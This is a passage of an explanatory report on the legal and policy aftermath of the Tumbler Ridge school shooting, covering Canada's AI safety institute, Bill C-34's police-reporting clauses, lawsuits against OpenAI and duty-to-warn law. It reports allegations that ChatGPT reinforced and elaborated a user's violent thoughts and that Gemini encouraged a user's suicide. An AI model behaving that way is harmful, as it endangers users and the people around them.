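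Reports differ on what the institute was asked to do. Osman reported that Solomon wanted its experts to assess OpenAI's new safety protocols. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* that the government said the institute would examine the company's model and give technical advice to Solomon's office.

Researchers examining the model could test whether ChatGPT helps a user who seems to be planning an attack. A review of the protocols would cover what happens after the software flags that user, including who reads the messages and who decides whether to call the police. The institute has more obvious expertise in testing the model. It would probably need help from police or threat-assessment specialists to review the protocols, because its listed projects have little to do with judging whether a particular person is dangerous.

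On April 10, at a Liberal Party convention in Montreal, Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. He promised that "we will get accountability."

Solomon did not define "protocols" in the remarks Karadeglija reported. The word most naturally means the company's written rules for flagging accounts, reviewing them and making referrals. If the protocols included the rules from June 2025, they could help settle the dispute over that decision. But the institute would need case records to see how staff applied the rules, and Solomon did not say it had any.

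He also gave no publication date or list of contents for the report. Judging by the assignment, it should have covered OpenAI's new safety protocols and perhaps the behaviour of its model. It is separate from the report OpenAI promised Solomon on how the company identifies high-risk users.

Solomon's April 10 announcement is the last known official statement on the institute's report, and no published version had been found by early December. In July, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website had its first blog post, dated July 8, but no report on OpenAI. The post, on what information AI evaluators should share, argued that clear and consistent reporting helps people make informed decisions.

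The institute may have given its findings to Solomon privately, since it was advising his office and OpenAI may have allowed access only on condition of confidentiality. A private report could still have helped the government write its bill. But it would not give the people of Tumbler Ridge the accountability Solomon promised, because they could not read the findings or learn whether OpenAI had acted on them.

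### The gap in the law

Before the shooting, no Canadian regulator knew about OpenAI's protocols or had the authority to scrutinize them, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the McGill research centre that Owen founded. The centre compared the case with an episode in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated millions of sexualized images of women and children without their consent. Regulators in Europe and Asia opened investigations, but Canada had no means of enforcement.

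Canadian law already required companies that provide internet services to report child sexual abuse material, so a legal duty to report threats of violence would have had some precedent. It would be harder to write, though, because child sexual abuse material is illegal in itself, while a violent story is usually legal and a company would have to judge what its author might do.

The government reconvened its expert panel on online harms while working on a bill. As late as April 10, Solomon did not directly say whether the bill would cover chatbots. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, settled the question when he introduced Bill C-34 on June 10.

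The government also introduced a long-awaited privacy bill that month, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). Bill C-34 contains the clauses on when a chatbot company should contact the RCMP.

### What Bill C-34 would do about police reporting

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, with authority over large social media and chatbot services. The cabinet would decide how many users a service needs to count as large. To be covered, a chatbot would also have to be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which ChatGPT can do. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on chatbot companies.

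Section 17 is the most relevant clause for Tumbler Ridge. It would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content on its service that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines would also cover what information the company should provide and how.

This is much broader than OpenAI's threshold. Canadian law generally treats suspicion as a lower standard than belief, and the clause does not require the danger to be imminent. The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 some OpenAI employees saw Van Rootselaar's messages as a sign of possible real violence. If so, the first account might well have qualified. The commission could write narrower guidelines, since section 17 lets it decide which of these cases a company should report. It would first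 have to consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner, and take account of privacy and freedom of expression.

Section 17 directs the commission to write guidelines on what companies should do, but it does not directly require companies to do anything. The commission could fine companies up to $10 million or 3 percent of their global revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the act, its regulations or the commission's orders. But a company that read the guidelines and decided against a referral would apparently face no penalty for that decision.

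The commission might also be able to use section 52 to require companies to call the police. That section would make companies follow any regulations on what to do when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. This reading would be a stretch, because other clauses treat mandatory reporting as something for the government to consider later.

Section 128 would require the responsible minister to start that later review of the act within three years of the section taking effect. If it took effect in mid-2027, the review could start as late as mid-2030. The report would have to assess how well companies' measures for notifying the police were working and recommend whether to make notification mandatory. The minister would have up to a year after finishing the review to present the report to Parliament.

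There is a reasonable case for waiting before making reports to the police mandatory. Nobody outside the companies knows how many users write messages like Van Rootselaar's, so a duty backed by heavy fines could overwhelm the RCMP with reports about people who would never have attacked anyone. Section 58 would require a chatbot company to tell the commission its criteria, "if any," for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, and which agencies it contacted. After a few years of these disclosures, the government would have much better evidence for deciding whether to impose a duty.

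The public would learn less than the commission. A company would have to publish its safety plan, but without the circumstances of individual police notifications or any details about them that could prejudice an investigation. It could also leave out confidential commercial or technical information, and OpenAI might try to withhold its referral criteria on that ground. The commission would still know the criteria, which no Canadian regulator did in June 2025.

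### Clauses on the chatbot itself

Other parts of the bill are stricter. Under section 51, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human. It would have to do the same if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm.

This duty might have helped Van Rootselaar if she told ChatGPT she meant to hurt herself or others. It probably would not have applied to a violent scenario she presented as fiction, because it depends on the user expressing an intention.

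Companies would also have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or manipulate users into emotional attachments that may lead them to withdraw from other people. These duties relate more closely to the plaintiffs' complaints about ChatGPT's answers than to the June 2025 decision.

Under section 12, nothing in the act requires a company to search its service proactively for harmful content. This protects users, since the law does not force companies to read everything users write. But it also lets a chatbot company look less carefully than OpenAI does and find fewer people to report. The company would still need some way to recognize a user's stated intention to kill, or its chatbot could not interrupt the conversation.

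The bill also exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with chatbots. Its rules would cover a teenager who described a shooting to ChatGPT, but not one who told a friend in a private message. This would surprise some users, who may consider both conversations equally private.

A company's employees could make submissions to the commission about its safety measures and ask it to keep their identities confidential. This clause may be of little use to staff like those who reportedly wanted to call the police in June 2025, because it applies to "a person in Canada," and the plaintiffs say nearly everyone who helped review the account was based in California. The commission would also use such a submission mainly to check whether the company was complying with the act, which does not require companies to report dangerous users.

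### Objections from both sides

Sharma welcomed the bill on June 11 and said it could not come soon enough, though it fell short of what British Columbia had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill does not include the federal duty to report that Eby had been seeking since March.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) and said its effectiveness would depend on the details. This is especially true of the police guidelines because the commission has yet to write them.

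Civil libertarians worry instead that unclear obligations and large fines would push companies to monitor their users more and tell the police more about them, as an Epoch Times article republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues.

The bill's text only partly supports this. Companies would not have to search for harmful content, and ignoring the police guidelines would not in itself lead to a fine. But a cautious company might not rely on those limits. It would have to tell the regulator how many users it had reported, and a low number would look bad after another attack. It would have little to lose by reporting a harmless person, who might never learn why the police had come.

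### Ottawa's reaction to the September reports

Follman's article about the shooter's conversations came out on September 24, while the bill was waiting for debate. The federal government responded that the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao.

Solomon's office said he had not known about the specific conversations, more than five months after he announced the institute's access to all of OpenAI's protocols. Either that access did not include the conversations or nobody had told him what was in them. There may have been a good reason, since the conversations were evidence in a police investigation. But if the institute had seen only the protocols, it could not have judged how well they had worked in this case.

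Follman's reporting also makes the clauses on chatbot behaviour look more important. In February, ministers mostly talked about when OpenAI should call the police, whereas the duty to reduce the risk of a chatbot encouraging violence applies to what ChatGPT tells its users.

### The bill in December

Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the official record of the bill, showed no debate beyond its introduction as of late August. MPs debated the bill in October and sent it to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16.

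By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller told the committee he was open to amendments, and he can largely decide which ones pass because the governing Liberals have a majority.

Miller also cited Tumbler Ridge there as an example of the real-world consequences of online hate. The example was odd, because the evidence against OpenAI concerns a user's private conversations with a chatbot. His remark fits a bill whose most disputed parts are about social media.

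The main dispute is over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) argues that millions of Canadians would have to verify their age before the new commission could exempt any service from the ban. Geist also criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important matters to later regulations. The definition of hate speech is also disputed. According to MediaPolicy.ca's account of the hearings, nobody proposed making the police guidelines mandatory.

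The powers of the new commission may get more attention. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said there were "big questions" about the scope of its authority (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). Those questions apply to section 17, under which unelected commissioners would decide when a company should give the police a user's private messages.

The commission would also take time to set up. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that the government estimated it would probably take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and issue rules or guidance. The bill would let a chairperson act alone until other members were in place, which might speed up the process. But even if Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, the police guidelines might not appear until 2028.

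### Pressure compared with law

OpenAI made its main commitments within about ten days of the February meeting. In the ten months since the shooting, the government has enacted no law requiring a chatbot company to report a user like Van Rootselaar, or even to tell a regulator how it decides which users to report.

| Subject | What ministers obtained by pressure | What Bill C-34 would add |
|---|---|---|
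| Referrals to police | Looser criteria, which OpenAI sets itself | Guidelines from a regulator, but no duty to follow them |
| Old cases | Altman's assurance that a reassessment was under way | No specific requirement |
| Contact with the RCMP | A promised direct contact | Guidelines on what to send and how |
| Outside scrutiny | Access to protocols for the institute, with no known published report | Required disclosure to a regulator, and partly to the public |
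| ChatGPT's responses | A promise to direct people in distress to local services | Required interruption of some conversations and measures against encouraging violence |
| If the company fails | More political pressure | Fines for breaking the binding duties |

Pressuring OpenAI was much faster than waiting for a commission to write guidelines, and it may already have protected people. OpenAI could change its criteria in weeks, and if it did reopen old cases, it may have found someone dangerous. The threat of legislation probably helped, although OpenAI told ministers in February that it had begun refining its criteria months earlier.

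Fraser had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not improve how it alerts the police, but the bill the government then wrote lets the company decide whether to alert them. The commission's guidelines would give OpenAI's staff something to cite if their managers disagreed with them about a case, but under the bill as introduced, the managers could still refuse to contact the police.

The bill would do more about companies that have not attracted a minister's attention, because OpenAI's promises to Solomon do not bind other chatbot companies. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar wrote that she would switch to another company's AI model. If she did, there is no sign that ministers have asked that company what it knew.

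## The lawsuits against OpenAI

While Parliament considered Bill C-34, people from Tumbler Ridge sued. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting in federal court in San Francisco. No court has yet decided whether any of the claims is valid. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all the lawsuits and has argued that any lawsuit about the attack belongs in British Columbia.

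### Who is suing

Maya Gebala's family filed the first lawsuit in March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, which is a trial court despite its name. Fortune (2026) reported that the family accused OpenAI of having "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack with many victims. The claim describes an event "like" the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the family did not allege that OpenAI knew about this particular attack.

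On April 29, families of the dead and injured filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco, one of them on Gebala's behalf. Their law firm, Edelson PC, works on contingency, so its clients pay nothing unless they win. The firm advertises the Tumbler Ridge cases to potential clients, so its public descriptions of them are partly marketing.

Thirty people who were at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. That brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Only two survivors had gunshot wounds, so most of the new plaintiffs probably want compensation mainly for psychological harm. Jay Edelson, their lead lawyer, told Bond that the complaints show "how many people's lives were really destroyed."

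British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) had reported in early July that the province was working on a case. Florida had already sued the company in June, accusing OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous.

McIntyre reported in November that the local school district had also sued, making it a plaintiff alongside members of its own staff. These cases add up to 39, so either two more plaintiffs had sued by then or one of the public bodies had filed more than one case.

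### What the plaintiffs must prove

According to Edelson PC's summary, the April complaints allege negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The September complaints make similar claims. The families therefore accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting from the start of the California litigation, although some early coverage, such as an April report by NPR, mentioned only negligence and a defective product.

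To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused their injuries. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. The plaintiffs' best evidence of carelessness is that the company's own reviewers reportedly recommended calling the police. They may also look for a pattern. In another case, a woman represented by Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former partner for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. If that is true, human review failed even more badly in that case than in June 2025, when OpenAI at least closed the shooter's account.

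A **wrongful death** claim lets close relatives recover their own losses when someone's wrongdoing kills a family member. It depends on the other claims, because the relatives must prove both the wrongdoing, such as negligence or a defective product, and that it caused the death. Survivors such as Gebala sue for personal injury instead.

To win on product liability, the plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT had a defect and that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm. They do not have to show that OpenAI was careless or should have called the police. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The victims were not using ChatGPT, but California also lets injured bystanders sue.

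Gebala's lawyers wrote that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" when it should have challenged them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects treating chatbots as defective products and sees the issue as free speech, NPR reported. He also said that what causes someone to commit an atrocity "is often not clear." Even if the plaintiffs convince a court that chatbots can be defective products, they could have trouble proving that GPT-4o caused the attack, since Van Rootselaar had other influences and chose to carry it out.

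**Aiding and abetting.** This is the gravest accusation and probably the hardest to prove. The plaintiffs generally have to show that OpenAI actually knew the shooter was going to commit a wrong and gave her substantial help or encouragement. Suspecting that she might be violent would not be enough, and failing to stop her usually would not be either. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack, largely because they had done little more than fail to keep the group off their services. The decision applied a federal anti-terrorism law, so it does not settle a claim under state law, but OpenAI can cite its reasoning.

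The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT talked to the shooter, which goes well beyond hosting her posts. But they also have to connect the help ChatGPT gave her with what OpenAI knew. The people known to have read her conversations read those on her first account, in June 2025, while at least some of the advice Follman reported came later, on her second account. Unless someone at OpenAI read the conversations on the second account before the attack, the plaintiffs may have to argue that a company knows whatever a user tells its chatbot.

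California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can win restitution and an injunction but not damages. The families probably want the injunction most, because compensation alone would not require OpenAI to change anything.

### What the province wants

British Columbia is seeking money to pay for the recovery in Tumbler Ridge and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could incite violence, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). In *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, Moon (2026) wrote that the suit is over the company's failure to notify the authorities, for which Altman had apologized.

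The money may be difficult to get. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services, such as sending police and ambulances, from whoever caused the emergency, unless a statute allows it. A government has a better case when it has lost its own property. The cost of replacing the school might therefore be recoverable, depending on who owns the building and whether the attack or a later decision made it unusable.

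To get the order, the province would have to show a real risk of future harm, since federal courts do not normally issue such orders for past harm alone. OpenAI can point to its looser referral criteria and more than 200 referrals in three months as evidence that it has already fixed the problem. The province can reply that OpenAI adopted the criteria voluntarily and could drop them.

For British Columbia, a court order could go further than Ottawa's Bill C-34, which would leave the decision to call the police with the company. OpenAI could be in contempt of court if it disobeyed the order. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge may be reluctant to supervise how a company reviews the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

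Niki Sharma, then attorney general, announced the lawsuit in a statement. Mall (2026) covered it the same day in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. Sharma said OpenAI "still has an opportunity to demonstrate accountability" through stronger safeguards and more transparency, which suggests the government would still consider a settlement.

### The failed mediation

On September 3, the day after the thirty new lawsuits were filed, Premier Eby said OpenAI had caused them by walking away from mediation. He called the company's conduct inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He also said the province fully supported the plaintiffs and intended to join the litigation, so long as this did not interfere with the families' access to justice.

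OpenAI's public comments that week were about the lawsuits. The day before Eby's accusation, Kwon promised that the company would take part in them in good faith. In the passages Bond quoted, he did not mention the mediation or explain why it had ended.

Eby's account is plausible but one-sided. Mediation is usually voluntary and confidential, so either party can leave, and outsiders rarely learn what was on offer. OpenAI may have refused to pay a reasonable amount or left because it thought the demands were too high. In April, CFJC Today had reported that the families were likely to seek US$1 billion. Eby was also about to oppose the company in court, and his government had been preparing its case for two months.

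If he is right about the sequence, though, the failure hurt OpenAI. The company went from seven lawsuits in San Francisco to 37 in one day, and a provincial government became an opponent less than three weeks later. The failure also looked bad beside the promise in Altman's letter to keep working with all levels of government.

### California or British Columbia

In mid-September, OpenAI's lawyers argued as their first defence that any legal action over the deaths and injuries should take place in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, American judges can dismiss a case they have the power to hear if a court elsewhere is adequate and clearly more convenient.

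OpenAI has a respectable argument for hearing the lawsuits in British Columbia. The shooting happened there, the victims lived there, and so do most of the police officers, doctors and teachers who could describe it. Gebala's family also filed the first lawsuit there, which makes it harder to argue that the province's courts are inadequate.

The individual plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone who helped review Van Rootselaar's account was based in California. This is their best point, because they need a trial to find out what OpenAI's staff knew and why its leaders did not call the police, rather than to establish that she killed eight people. A California court can order those people to testify much more easily than a Canadian one can.

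They also argued that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would leave some families with little more than funeral costs. The province compensates relatives mainly for financial losses, such as the income of a parent who supported them. A 12-year-old usually supports nobody, so the damages for a child's death are very low. California does not compensate relatives for grief either, but it lets juries award damages for the loss of love and companionship.

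The difference is smaller for survivors. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set the cap at $100,000 in 1978, and inflation has since raised it to more than $400,000. The courts do not cap damages for the cost of future care, which could be the largest part of a claim like Gebala's.

The argument about money is morally powerful but legally weaker than it looks. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court approved the dismissal of a case about a plane crash in Scotland, although the manufacturers were American and Scottish law was less generous to the victims' families. It held that less favourable law should normally carry little weight unless the other court offers effectively no remedy. It also gave less deference to foreign plaintiffs' choice of an American court. The families will have to argue that being paid only funeral costs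 is effectively no remedy, or rely on the witnesses in California.

British Columbia has strengthened the plaintiffs' position by filing its own lawsuit in San Francisco, only days after OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in the province. Judges consider which place has the greater interest in deciding a dispute, and it is awkward for OpenAI to argue that British Columbia does when the province's own government chose to sue in California.

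Even if the lawsuits stay in San Francisco, the families may not get California's more generous rules. A judge there must still decide which place's law governs each issue, and could apply British Columbia's limits on damages to deaths that happened in the province. Where the cases are heard still matters a great deal, because it affects which witnesses must appear and whether a jury sees Altman's apology.

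Moving the lawsuits to Canada would also have a drawback for OpenAI. The company has argued that the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects conversations with chatbots, and a Canadian court is very unlikely to apply it. OpenAI's preference for British Columbia suggests that it is more worried about American juries and damages than about losing this defence.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

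The cases are before U.S. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel reported, and argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. On November 18, it again asked the court to end the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Bot Mutiny wrongly dated this request to December 7, when a less redacted version became public, according to IT之家.

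The most significant ruling so far concerns whether the shooter's conversations stay sealed. On December 3, Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for the parts about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press. The next known deadline is therefore December 17. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

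The judge could first decide where the case should be heard. If she agrees with OpenAI, the plaintiffs would probably have to start again in British Columbia, and she would not need to decide whether the company had a duty to warn. She could attach conditions to that ruling, such as requiring OpenAI to accept the Canadian court's authority. The plaintiffs would surely also ask her to require access to OpenAI's records and staff.

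If the cases stay in her court, Corley will have to decide whether the complaints state valid claims. At this stage she must generally assume that the alleged facts are true, so OpenAI's statistics about how often ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests should carry less weight than they would at trial. But she may read the conversations that the plaintiffs quote, and she need not accept a description of them that the text plainly contradicts.

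The judge could rule differently on each claim. For example, she could dismiss the aiding and abetting claim for failing to allege knowledge and let the negligence or product claims continue. Judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a complaint that fails the first time, so a loss for the plaintiffs on these motions might not be final.

If any claims survive, the plaintiffs can start gathering evidence from inside OpenAI. Because the 41 cases rest on largely the same facts, the court might try a few first to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. That would give OpenAI and the families another reason to negotiate, and this time the plaintiffs would have the company's records.

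## Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the police about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, at least under current California law. A duty to warn is an obligation to alert a threatened person or the police to danger from someone else. California judges have mostly limited it to therapists whose patients threaten particular people, and the plaintiffs want a court to extend it to a chatbot company. Their claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter may have a better chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, because those claims do not depend on a duty to warn.

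### The general rule and its exceptions

Under American common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, people generally have no duty to protect others from a third person. Someone who overhears a stranger threatening to shoot a neighbour has a strong moral reason to call the police, but if he stays silent and the neighbour dies, the family will usually lose a lawsuit against him.

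One exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person, usually because that person depends on the defendant or is partly under its control. In 2018 the Supreme Court of California held that universities have such a relationship with their students, in the case of a student stabbed by a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. OpenAI had no comparable relationship with the people who died in Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs have to rely on its relationship with the shooter.

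The law also makes an exception when the defendant created the danger or made it worse. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had encouraged reckless driving.

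Even when an exception applies, a court can refuse to impose a duty for policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the same court explained that judges must find a special relationship or another recognized source of duty before they consider those reasons. Foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty, which is a problem for the plaintiffs because their strongest evidence is about how much OpenAI's staff knew.

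### Tarasoff and its limits

The plaintiffs' main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. According to the court's opinion, he didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) says that Poddar did name her.

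The psychologist told the campus police, orally and in writing, that Poddar should be confined. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents. Poddar killed her two months later.

Her parents sued the university, the clinicians and the police. A trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court of California had to assume the complaint was true, as Judge Corley generally must now. It ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps.

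The therapists had called the police, which is what the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, and the court still let Tarasoff's family sue them for not doing enough. But the court found that the police officers had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they knew about the threat and had questioned Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either Tarasoff or Poddar. OpenAI can argue that, like the officers, it had worrying information about someone it was not treating.

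Four years later, the court refused to extend the duty to threats against the public in general. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a violent teenager who had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The child's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police and families, but the court found no duty to warn because the teenager had not threatened an identifiable child.

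*Thompson* is probably OpenAI's best precedent. The county had the teenager in custody and knew he had threatened to kill, and it still had no duty to tell the police.

California's legislature narrowed psychotherapists' liability further in 1985. Victims can now sue a therapist for failing to protect them only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. An appeals court widened the rule slightly in 2004 by allowing the threat to reach the therapist through the patient's family, but it still required an identifiable victim.

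Even therapists have this duty in only some US states. Lior counts 29 that require them to warn or protect potential victims and another 17 that permit them to do so.

### The comparison with a therapist

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compared the case to *Tarasoff* in a filing on October 29, McIntyre reported. He argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, so OpenAI had a responsibility to act on its reviewers' warnings.

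His first premise has some factual support. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT recommended professional help to her more than 500 times, so she must often have written things that seemed to call for it. But the recommendations also help OpenAI, because a chatbot that keeps referring a user to a therapist is not obviously being presented as one.

Therapists also use professional training to assess patients, and they can start the process of confining someone dangerous. OpenAI could close Van Rootselaar's account, but it had no power over her outside ChatGPT.

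OpenAI argues in its November 18 motion that the duty to warn does not apply because "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law."

This is true, but the 1985 law limits the liability of psychotherapists and does not define anyone else's duties. If OpenAI is not a psychotherapist, it cannot claim that protection, and the judge must still decide the general question of whether it had a special relationship with the shooter. The *Tarasoff* court itself reasoned from older cases about other relationships, including those between doctors and patients with contagious diseases.

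A judge would still find it odd to impose a broader duty on a chatbot company than on a trained psychologist, so OpenAI could lose the argument about licences but benefit from the rule about identifiable victims.

*Tarasoff* would be easier to extend to an app sold as therapy, because such an app invites users to trust it as they would a therapist. Extending the duty to such apps is "legally plausible," according to *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. ChatGPT also writes code and plans holidays, so the plaintiffs would have to show that its conversations with this user had become something like treatment.

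### What OpenAI's reviewers knew

Stacey next argues that people at OpenAI read the conversations. The company cannot deny this, since O'Leary described the human review to the Canadian government. Lior considers the case "relatively straightforward" for that reason. She distinguishes a broad duty to watch every user from a narrow duty that covers only conversations a company's software has already flagged.

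OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, which distinguishes the case from some other chatbot lawsuits. In *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior also discusses, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to his complaint, Google's system flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. The flags alone do not prove that any employee knew the son was in danger. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The staff review would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known what the Tumbler Ridge shooter planned.

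OpenAI's best response is that knowing something about a person does not create a special relationship with them. *Tarasoff* supports this, because the court held that the campus police had no special relationship with the killer or the victim, and so had no duty to warn her.

Lior gives one reason to be less cautious about imposing a duty to warn on chatbot companies than on therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a patient's confidence, but the law protects chatbot conversations much less, so a company sacrifices less confidentiality when it reports a user. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it also weakens the comparison with therapists, because confidentiality is a large part of what makes a therapist's relationship with a patient special.

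The last premise is that OpenAI's own staff saw a threat. The plaintiffs allege that the reviewers found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people," as Bond reported. In one complaint, they call the reviewers "trained threat-assessment professionals," which makes them sound more like the clinicians in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI replies that it concluded the case did not meet its referral threshold.

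That reply does not answer the legal question, because a company cannot avoid a legal duty by adopting a stricter test for when to report. At this stage, Judge Corley cannot resolve the dispute over what the reviewers concluded. If she accepts the plaintiffs' version for now, she still faces the harder question of who the reviewers thought was in danger.

The phrase "real people" could refer to anyone. Fortune (2026) points out that violent language in conversations with AI is often diffuse and doesn't identify a target, and that courts will have to decide how specific a threat must be. Follman reports that OpenAI closed an account over scenarios about a famous mall. If that was the June account, the identifiable victims would be shoppers there, not students in Tumbler Ridge.

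The plaintiffs could respond that this distinction makes little sense when the warning would go to the police. Officers who visited Van Rootselaar's home because of a threat against a mall might have protected everyone she could have attacked. This argument is sensible, but the parents in *Thompson* also argued that the county should have told the police, and they lost.

British Columbia and the school district face the further difficulty that the duty in *Tarasoff* is to protect people from violence, which gives little support to a public body seeking to recover its costs from an attack.

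### If Canadian law applies

Corley might decide that British Columbia's law governs the duty, in which case *Tarasoff* would not bind her. Canadian law also starts from the rule that people generally have no duty to act to protect others. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party owed no duty to a teenager injured in a car crash caused by a drunk guest. But the court recognized that a duty to act can arise when a defendant runs a commercial enterprise that carries responsibilities to the public. The plaintiffs could argue that running a popular chatbot is such an enterprise, though no Canadian court is known to have said so.

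Canadian judges have also considered when a professional may break a confidence to prevent violence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of aggravated assault told an expert working for his lawyer that he planned to kill prostitutes. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the expert to disclose this because the danger was clear, serious and imminent.

The ruling could help the plaintiffs in two ways. The court accepted an identifiable group of possible victims, so the students at a particular school might qualify if the shooter had mentioned that school. It also held that a danger could be imminent without a set date, as long as the threat created a sense of urgency. But the court only permitted the expert to speak and did not hold that he had a duty to, and OpenAI already had considerable freedom to call the RCMP.

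### A duty OpenAI took on itself

The plaintiffs might not need a special relationship if OpenAI had volunteered to protect people. Someone who undertakes to protect others must generally use reasonable care if people rely on the effort or if doing it badly increases their danger. For example, a town that hires a lifeguard can be liable if swimmers trust him to watch the water and he doesn't.

OpenAI had a team that reviewed violent conversations and sometimes referred users to the police, so it had undertaken some protective work. But nobody in Tumbler Ridge is known to have relied on that team, or even known about it. It is also not clear that a careless review left the town in more danger than no review would have. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban made things worse by driving Van Rootselaar to an account that OpenAI had not connected to her, but she could have opened another account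 even without a ban.

OpenAI's public statements do not add much, because its firmer promise to notify the police came only after the attack.

Holding OpenAI liable because it had a review team could also discourage other companies from having one. Fortune warns that AI companies might monitor less to avoid learning things that would trigger a legal duty. Lior shares the concern but expects courts to reject willful blindness when there is clear evidence that serious harm is occurring. Her narrow duty for flagged conversations would fit what happened in June 2025, but it would still give companies a reason to make their software flag fewer users.

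### Liability for what ChatGPT told the shooter

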